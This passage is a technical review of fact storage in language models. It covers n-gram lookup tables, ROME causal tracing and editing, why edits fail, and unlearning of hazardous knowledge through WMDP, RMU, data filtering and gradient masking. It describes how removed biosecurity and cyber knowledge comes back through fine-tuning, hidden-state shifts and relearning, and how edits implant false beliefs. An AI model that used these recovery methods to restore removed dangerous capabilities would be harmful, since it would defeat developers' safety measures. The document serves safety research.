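Several larger models now have similar tables. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in n-gram embeddings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion in the rest of the model. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B has a table of 20.5 billion parameters in addition to the 35 billion in its name, according to *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026). These tables are appealing partly because they are cheaper to store. Their rows depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch them in advance from ordinary memory instead of keeping them in the GPU's expensive memory.

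*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that zeroing the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lowered its PopQA score by 36.8 points, from about 52 to 16. The answers were still well formed, but their facts were often wrong.

Their work on compressing the tables gives better evidence about what the tables contain. Storing each number in about one bit, which blurs the vectors without removing them, lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 3.87 points overall. The loss was 6.24 points on the least popular quarter of entities and 1.51 on the most popular. Accuracy did not fall when only the gates used the compressed rows, so the loss came from the retrieved content. Compression is much milder than zeroing, and a general disruption of the layers would not obviously lower accuracy most on the least popular entities.

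The gates follow the same pattern. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model answered Anthony Burgess with the full tables and Ellen Gilchrist with the compressed ones. Across 4,000 questions, frequent rows made up 32% of the two-token lookups examined but 3.8% of their estimated importance. The table is thus most active on rare names, unlike the word-pair tables from OLMo, whose top entries were common phrases such as "its own".

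Even so, the row for "Pianoplayers" might not contain the author's name. It might only help the model identify the novel, and a later layer might then supply "Anthony Burgess". Blurring the row would cause the same error either way. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) shows that a table can be useful even if its contents are not learned. It trained an image generator with a table of fixed random numbers, and image quality by one standard measure was almost the same as with a learned table. A random row still identifies which pattern occurred, and later layers can learn to use that information. Repeating this control on a language model and testing its factual recall would help show whether the rows store facts or only identify phrases.

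### What a lookup table reveals about ordinary transformers

Engram's success at layer 2 supports the view that the early layers of ordinary transformers use part of their capacity to join tokens into words and names. A table can do some of this joining, which improves the model's predictions. But this doesn't show where a model without a table stores facts, since Kocur's results suggest that models can arrange the same knowledge in different ways.

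The rest of the architecture also affects what a table takes over. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) added an Engram-style table of 1.77 billion parameters to Metis-1.6 Logos, a model with about 10 billion other parameters. During training, the table's gates closed almost completely, to averages between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the table changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Vollmer suggests that the first two layers, which have a built-in way of combining neighbouring tokens, already did what the table was meant to do, and that phrases sharing rows added noise. The training run also used a different optimizer from the one intended, so the cause is uncertain.

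These experiments show that a shallow path keyed by several tokens can become important for recall if designers build one and the model learns to use it, but they don't measure W_U W_E. Some plans would confine dangerous knowledge to removable weights during training. The closed gates in Metis suggest that such plans could fail, because a model may leave those weights unused and store the knowledge elsewhere.

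## Editing a fact with ROME, and whether location guides the edit

An ordinary transformer has no separate table of facts, so correcting a fact means choosing which weights to change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to edit the weights there. The edits did well on the paper's own tests, but in later experiments the traced location was a poor guide to where an edit would work.

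### Causal tracing

Suppose a model continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs it three times:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model normally and save the residual stream at every position and layer.
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer recognizes the Space Needle and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
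3. **Restored run.** Keep the noise, but put back one saved state at one position and layer, and let the later layers continue from there.

The total effect is the probability lost to the noise, and a state's indirect effect is the probability that restoring it brings back:

TE = P_clean(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

IE = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

If the noise cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.5, that state recovers half of the loss.

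Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original state after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts at the end of the subject's name, a process that Geva and colleagues later described as subject enrichment.

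Tracing cannot measure the direct path for a prompt like this one, because the path starts from "of", whose embedding is the same in all three runs. If the prompt ended with the subject, as in "Barack", the noise would disturb the direct path too. But restoring the stream at "Barack" would bring back both the clean embedding and everything the early layers had added, so the trace could not separate the direct path from a path through those layers.

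### The ROME update

An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W as a key-value store. The key k is the list of neuron activations that W receives, and the value Wk is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris requires a key k\* that represents the Space Needle and a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris".

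Meng and colleagues get k\* by running the model on texts that end with "Space Needle" after various random openings, and averaging the activations at the last token. They find v\* by gradient descent. The search looks for a vector that makes "Paris" probable when the MLP writes it at "Needle", while keeping the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were. The new matrix is

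Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the desired value and the MLP's current output. The matrix C records which combinations of activations are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from them. The update has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

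Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

so s is the fraction of the edit that reaches that key. Ideally, it would be near 1 whenever the text mentions the Space Needle and near 0 otherwise.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of false facts. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer also reached 100% on the original prompts, but the true answer stayed more probable for only 40.4% of the similar subjects. Edits generalized best at middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, and Meng and colleagues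 took this to confirm the traced location.

### Traced location and edit success

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit a particular fact. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and edited each fact with ROME at each of nine layers. They mainly measured how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

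The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures there. Those failures are expected, because the edit writes to the subject's position and no later attention head can carry it to the end of the prompt. With scores this close to the maximum, there is also little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with scores on paraphrases and similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with a second dataset.

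They then tested whether tracing was useful for tasks other than inserting a false fact, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. The erasure result matters most for unlearning because it suggests that tracing a fact does not show which layer to change to remove it.

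To explain this, Hase and colleagues propose that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have written: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the additive residual stream, where a large enough vector from one layer can outweigh the rest. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle MLP could store any given fact. Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing, because it helped to show that the end of the subject's name is a good position to edit.

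Tracing may also be too unstable to pick out one layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location led to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, traced whole categories of facts in GPT-2 models and found similar important regions for related categories, but no distinct location for each subcategory.

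Some later results are more favorable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, layers with stronger tracing effects also had higher edit success (rank correlation 0.98), but this relationship was much weaker in Dream (0.33). In a Gemma 3 model that processes images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that editing the layers identified by tracing worked slightly better than editing the last three layers, a weak baseline (95.2% of edits succeeded versus 94.8%).

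Editing may not require choosing a separate layer for each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the same layer was best for a majority of the facts it examined. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that the best layer varied more when it edited facts in English and compared each edit with the change needed in another language. For Hindi, no layer was best for more than 27 of 82 facts. Yet choosing the best layer for each fact reduced the mismatch only from 0.895 to 0.801.

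A successful edit is also weak evidence that the model stored anything at the edited location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, heads selected by a classifier worked far better than random ones. When they optimized the intervention, random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing a single random head, and five of the 24 heads they tested each matched fine-tuning across all layers. The experiment concerned truthfulness rather than individual facts, but the same objection applies to ROME, because its search for v\* is also an optimization.

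### How edits hold up in use

In CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write neither. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tested MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes. After 1,000 edits, 51.5% succeeded by the probability test, but the model wrote the new answer, without the old one, in 1.8% of cases.

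Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used edits to correct questions that models had answered wrongly. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat under realistic conditions, whereas the usual tests give about 96%. For ROME on Llama-3-8b, Yang and colleagues changed the conditions in stages, with each row below keeping the changes above it:

| Test condition | ROME's success |
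|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3% |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% |

The usual test feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each next prediction. Once the model has received "Wilhelm Conrad", it may complete "Röntgen" without the edit's help, perhaps through a shallow path. The largest drop came from letting the model decide when to stop. It often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, so the 55.6% does not mean that the other edits had no effect. Repeated editing did far more damage, and after 1,000 sequential edits ROME's success under realistic conditions was 0.1% on all three models tested.

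Edits also spread poorly to related facts. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the answer to "Which country is the Space Needle in?" should change, but its height should not. On RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that typical methods updated 62.5% of the facts that should change and disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The 62.5% may overstate how well edits spread, because *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the answers in its RippleEdits test set appear word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by repeating the new answer. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updates can turn correct answers wrong up to five links away from the updated fact.

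The ROME formula suggests why some consequences of an edit don't follow. The edit takes effect when the MLP receives a key close to k\*, which normally requires the subject's name in the text. An early test, *but is it really in rome limitations of the rome model*, found that the prompt mostly had to contain the subject tokens used for the edit. *SUIT* (2025) tested AlphaEdit, a later method from the same family, on RippleEdits. AlphaEdit scored 48.2% on questions that combine the edit with a fact about the new answer, but 0% on those that reach the edited fact from a different subject.

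In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a harder test with 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. They implanted each claim in Llama 3.3 70B, then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Claims implanted with AlphaEdit mostly failed to carry over to these tasks. Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true often worked, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The comparison was demanding for AlphaEdit because each claim came with several paragraphs of background, which the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits.

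The old answer may still be in the model after an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studied edited models that gave the old answer again when certain text came before the prompt. It traced this partly to later attention layers, which brought information about the old answer to the last position.

### What the direct path does to an edit

ROME changes one MLP matrix and leaves the direct path, W_U W_E, unchanged. This hardly matters for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", because the edit only has to outweigh whatever small bias the direct path adds to the logits after "of".

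It matters more when the old answer directly follows the subject. Suppose an editor wants "Barack" to continue with "Smith" instead of "Obama". The invented numbers below are contributions to the logit of "Obama" minus that of "Smith", with the normalization held fixed:

| Component | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | +3 | +3 |
| Edited MLP | +1 | −7 |
| Other layers | +2 | +2 |
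| Total | +6 | −2 |

The MLP's contribution has to change by 8 to put "Smith" ahead by 2. Without the direct path's +3, a change of 5 would be enough. ROME would find the larger change by itself, because its search for v\* runs the whole model, including the direct path.

But the search covers only a few contexts, and in others the key will differ from k\*. If a fraction s of the edit arrives and the other terms stay the same, the total is 6 − 8s, so "Smith" leads only when s is above 0.75. Without the direct path, the total would be 3 − 5s and s would only have to be above 0.6, so a strong direct path makes the edit more fragile. The editor could aim for a larger lead, but the same fraction s would then cause a larger change in unrelated texts. Later layers might also undo part of the edit, as they do in self-repair.

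The same problem can arise inside an answer that takes several tokens. If an edit changes a company's location to New Delhi, the model may output "New", but the direct path from "New" still favours "York".

### Changing a row of the embedding or unembedding matrix

To remove the +3 itself, an editor has to change the vector for "Barack" in W_E or the vector for "Obama" in W_U, because the entry for this pair is their dot product, u_Obama · e_Barack. Other token pairs use these vectors too. Changing e_Barack alters the direct path's score for every token that might follow "Barack", and it changes the input to every layer whenever the name appears.

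Changing u_Obama alters the logit of "Obama" in every context. To lower the entry by an amount c, the editor can subtract c e_Barack / |e_Barack|² from u_Obama. If the final residual stream is x, the logit of "Obama" then changes by

−c (e_Barack · x) / (|e_Barack|² ρ)

leaving aside the normalization's learned gain. The stream after "Michelle" may well point partly in the direction of e_Barack. If it does so 40% as strongly as e_Barack itself, a correction of 3 for "Barack" also costs "Obama" 1.2 after "Michelle", before the division by ρ.

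In models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, such as GPT-2, the same change also alters the input embedding of "Obama". Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that training shapes such matrices mainly for output, so adjusting a row to suit the input could easily harm predictions.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, show that W_E can be changed more selectively. Their method, EMBER, makes a model lose knowledge of a whole topic. It splits token embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share, identifies those related to the topic, and subtracts only these. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, EMBER alone reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic from 84.4% to 45.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on similar topics fell from 92.4% to 85.4%.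 Adding random noise to the same embeddings left accuracy on the topic at 76.9%, so the direction of the change mattered. The experiment does not isolate the direct path.

When Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with an MLP edit to erase Harry Potter, the model could still answer a question about Prince Harry. Erasure did more harm to tokens closer to the topic. After they erased Valentine's Day, the model answered a request for a romantic film with a repetitive loop. They left W_U unchanged because even small changes to it had badly degraded the text in early experiments. Gemma normally uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so W_U keeps an intact copy of the original embeddings, which someone could copy back to the input.

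*HeadEdit* (2026) adjusts the final state only at selected steps of generation, which is equivalent to using a slightly different W_U for those steps. This limits the effect on other contexts, but leaves the stored weights, and whatever knowledge they hold, unchanged.

### Checks on an edit

An editor should run at least four checks, and let the model write freely instead of only comparing probabilities:

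| Check | Example | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "To visit the Space Needle, fly to" | The edit depends on the original wording |
| Reversed order | "A famous tower in Paris is the" | The edit works only after the subject's name |
| Bare adjacent pair | "Barack" with nothing after it | A direct or shallow path still favours the old token |
| Unrelated uses of the token | "Michelle", which should still lead to "Obama" | The edit changed the token everywhere |

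Meng and colleagues acknowledged that ROME edits a fact in only one direction and that changing both directions requires two edits. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found serious failures in most editing methods when the edited fact was tested in reverse, and *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes the problem as common to all editing algorithms.

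The bare pair needs testing both at the start of a text and after other words. A single ROME edit can make GPT-2 XL or GPT-J collapse, and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that nearly all such cases involved a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. Llama and Mistral models did not have this problem because their tokenizers put a marker before the first word.

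Tests of unrelated uses should cover both the old and new tokens. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests other contexts that require the same target token and measures how far predictions shift on random text. Negated questions are also useful, because *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models can give the new answer even when the question has the opposite meaning.

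If the model still predicts "Obama" after "Barack" alone, the editor can run the necessity test by subtracting the embedding of "Barack" from the final state. If "Smith" then becomes the top prediction, the direct path was keeping "Obama" on top. If "Obama" remains the top prediction, the layers' output also scores it above "Smith", and changing the direct path alone would not be enough.

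## Removing dangerous knowledge, after training and during it

An edit changes one answer, but a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has to remove a whole subject, and some people may try hard to recover it. Researchers call this kind of removal from a trained model unlearning.

The direct path could hold a little of this knowledge. Technical names often consist of two tokens, and completing one takes only an association between neighbouring tokens, such as "Petri" and "dish". But to explain or plan a procedure, the model has to keep track of the goal, the materials and the steps so far. That information is in earlier tokens, which the direct path never receives, so by itself the path could finish the names of organisms and substances but not describe what to do with them.

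### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Most research on this problem uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with an unlearning method. Experts wrote 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that precedes or borders on dangerous information, and the researchers removed anything sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biosecurity questions as a private test. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a proxy for the sensitive ones.

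WMDP cannot detect knowledge in the direct path. Every prompt ends with "Answer:", so the direct path favours the same answer every time, as with the athletes' sports. The model's choice is whichever of the letters A to D has the highest logit, so the direct path would score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The unlearning method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes a few early layers so that hazardous text produces a hidden state the later layers can't use. Let h(t) be the residual stream at token t after a chosen layer ℓ, and h₀(t) the same state in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimizes

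L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, c sets the length of the target vector and α weights the second term. The first average runs over hazardous text, such as the biology papers behind the questions, and pushes every token's state towards the same long, meaningless vector. The second runs over Wikipedia text and holds the states there close to their original values. RMU changes only the MLPs in layer ℓ and the two layers before it. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set ℓ to 7. They found this layer by trying several, so the choice is no evidence that the model stores biology there.

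These were the scores, in percent, before and after unlearning. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions and measures what the model should keep:

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The overall drop in MMLU was small, but the drop was larger in subjects close to the dangerous knowledge. Zephyr's score on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

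RMU is still one of the strongest methods of its kind. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested it with eight other unlearning methods on three recent mixture-of-experts models. They then put each unlearned model through ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions, after taking the life-science portions out of that data. The biosecurity scores changed as follows:

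| Model | Original | After RMU | After RMU and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Fine-tuning thus restored 87%, 97% and 64% of the lost points, although that wasn't its goal and the data contained little information about biology. Most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights after RMU. The cybersecurity scores recovered less. In Qwen3.5, they fell from 57.6% to 27.5% after RMU, then rose to 40.6% after fine-tuning.

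Gradient ascent, a harsher method that trains the model to predict hazardous text badly, lowered Qwen3.5's biosecurity score to 25.0%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.4% to 28.1%. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tradeoff across six methods, including RMU. Either the knowledge came back when the prompt emphasized certain keywords, or the method damaged the model's handling of prompts in general.

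### Tests of removal

A model that answers badly may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but fail to express it. Researchers can check by looking for the answer in the model's intermediate states, for instance with the logit lens. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) used such readouts, along with reworded prompts, to try to recover facts that researchers had "deleted" with model editing. In some experiments, the attacks recovered as many as 89% of the facts. An attack counted as a success if the right answer was among a small number of candidates, even if it wasn't ranked first. This standard is reasonable for secrets because an attacker can often check a short list.

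*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such leaks. It derives an upper limit on how much information about the right answer the output reveals, and a lower limit on how much the hidden states contain. Changing only the final stage of the model can bring the upper limit close to zero without affecting the lower limit, which depends on the earlier layers. This proves that the hidden states can contain information that the output doesn't reveal, but it doesn't establish how often a given method leaves the answer there.

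A readout that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of a model after applying RMU, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU had not merely hidden the information. But a probe can find only what the model computed on that run. If RMU scrambles the question in layers 5 to 7, the later layers never retrieve the answer, so no probe will find it, even if the weights needed to retrieve it are intact. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, and its performance came back. They had already suspected that changing three layers might obscure knowledge more than remove it.

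The blog post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* supports this explanation. Cancelling the disruptive component in the residual stream made the model mostly coherent on hazardous topics again and restored a significant proportion of its knowledge. Some of the knowledge did not return, so RMU also seems to do deeper damage.

The wording of a test also affects how much a model seems to have forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examined a model that had unlearned facts about fictional authors. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the usual sentence pattern of an answer, which the model could hardly produce any more. When the researchers supplied the opening of that sentence, up to the author's name, the model gave the right name about 90% of the time.

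*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that a shift in the hidden states, computed from English questions alone, recovered unlearned information in other languages as well as in English. Random shifts recovered much less. If one general shift undoes the unlearning of many separate facts, the unlearning probably did not erase them one by one.

Relearning tests examine the weights more directly, but fine-tuning on the forgotten facts could teach them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by splitting the facts into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess the second from the first. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on the first group and tested it on the second. Accuracy on the second group rose to 88% of its level before unlearning. Because the fine-tuning never mentioned those facts, the information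 must already have been in the model.

Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning may look more robust when the model learned the facts in a late round of fine-tuning than when it learned them in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Tests with invented authors use facts learned in fine-tuning, whereas the dangerous knowledge in a real model mostly comes from pretraining, so these tests may overstate how robust a method is.

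### What unchanged embeddings can keep

RMU does not change W_E, W_U or the final normalization, so the product W_U W_E is the same after unlearning. If the direct path could complete a technical name before unlearning, it still can. Its influence may shrink on hazardous text, because RMU adds a long vector that increases ρ, the divisor in the final normalization. Its influence returns once fine-tuning removes that vector.

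The embeddings also preserve whatever the layers use to recognize a term. This can matter a lot, since Suslik and colleagues made a model lose much of its knowledge of a topic by altering only its token embeddings. Intact embeddings could speed up later fine-tuning because the model would not have to relearn the vocabulary. But they can't preserve the content of a procedure, which depends on combinations of tokens.

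This limits what an auditor can learn from a model's weights without running it. Chen and colleagues used word-pair tables to compare toxicity in two versions of Llama 2. If an auditor made a similar table for Zephyr-7B, RMU would leave 30 of its 33 paths unchanged. An index of dangerous word pairs would hardly fall, even if RMU had removed all the knowledge useful for making weapons.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, measured how far a model's weights move when it is tuned to be less toxic. They tuned GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse continuations. GPT-2's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every part of both models, including the token embeddings, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The MLP vectors that promote toxic words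 remained, but GPT-2 activated them less because many tiny changes had together shifted the residual stream away from the states that trigger them. Llama 2's chat version went through a different and longer process, but the result makes it more plausible that its word-pair table stayed the same simply because tuning hardly changes the embeddings.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous text out of the pretraining data. This affects all weights at once, so the developer doesn't need to know where the model would have stored the knowledge.

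O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered biology related to weapons out of training data. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 relevant papers, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version of the filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored those it judged harmless. The whole filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

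O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the excluded kind of text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training withstood. The models were less capable than their size would allow, because the researchers stopped extending the training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the biosecurity questions. A more capable model might infer more of the excluded knowledge from the remaining text.

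Filtering probably leaves some of the vocabulary in the training data. A document that mentions only one listed term passes the filter, so the model can still learn to complete the name, through the direct path or otherwise, but it lacks the detailed text around the name. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as when a search tool supplies it. None of the defences they tried, alone or together, stopped an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

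Filter quality is another weak point. Harmful passages turn up in otherwise harmless documents, and removing a whole document also discards its harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens instead of documents.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtering by leaving viral proteins out of the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but no worse at predicting other proteins. The models predict hidden amino acids, and each hidden amino acid has the same placeholder embedding, whatever the protein. The lost ability must therefore have depended on the layers, and filtering kept it from developing there.

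Developers can do more during pretraining than filter the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also, at intervals during training, used gradient ascent to make the model worse at predicting such text. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Gradient ascent is a crude method, and it ruined Qwen3.5 when Jin and colleagues applied it after training, but during pretraining the model can keep learning everything else between the gradient ascent steps. In the *DETER* experiments, the trade-off with performance on other text improved as the models grew.

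### Confining knowledge to weights that a developer can delete

Filtering removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. An alternative is to let the model learn it in a known part of the network, then delete that part from the public version. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which indicates how to change the weight to improve the prediction. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the data. An example updates the weights as usual where the mask is 1 and has no effect on them where it is 0.

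Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. In a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology, and trained the model on Wikipedia. Each article had one of three labels:

- **Biology.** The whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
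- **Certainly not biology.** The model has to predict the text with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learns to do without them.
- **Uncertain.** Training proceeds as usual and may change any weight.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero for good. They then measured how much biology text each model needed, in a fine-tuning mixture with other articles, to predict biology as well as a model trained on everything:

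| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. A model with masking or strict filtering had to train on the equivalent of two thirds of that, while about a tenth was enough after RMU. Masking made training on general knowledge 5% to 6% less efficient.

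Its main advantage over filtering is in handling text that the labels miss. In an earlier experiment, Shilov and colleagues taught a small model English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% as much. The unlabelled Spanish text had mostly changed the reserved weights even without a gradient mask, presumably because those weights were already the most useful for predicting Spanish. The unused lookup table in Metis led to the worry that a model may leave optional storage unused. The method partly answers this worry, because the gradient mask lets labelled text update only the reserved weights.

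The Spanish experiment also gives indirect evidence about the direct path. Because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks, Shilov and colleagues let both languages update the embeddings, and they did not delete the embeddings afterwards. The direct path could therefore have kept Spanish word pairs. Even so, with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as one trained without any. If the path kept anything, it helped little on average, although a few strong pairs could have survived without changing the average much.

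All these results come from small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related design on models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each layer a small extra MLP for each sensitive subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for private code, the programming language Lisp. Without a subject's MLPs, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data, and the gap between these models and a fully trained one widened with size. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering.

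The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches from a sensitive subject also updated the shared weights, which include the embedding and unembedding matrices. The direct path could therefore learn from virology papers and remain in every version of the model. Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning per subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to partly succeed.

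For an existing model, Jin and colleagues propose moving the dangerous knowledge into new experts before deleting it. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer, each copied from an expert that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Further training sends hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text to the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the rest. On Qwen3.5, this lowered the biosecurity score from 83.2% to 32.4%. After the 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the score was 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for RMU.

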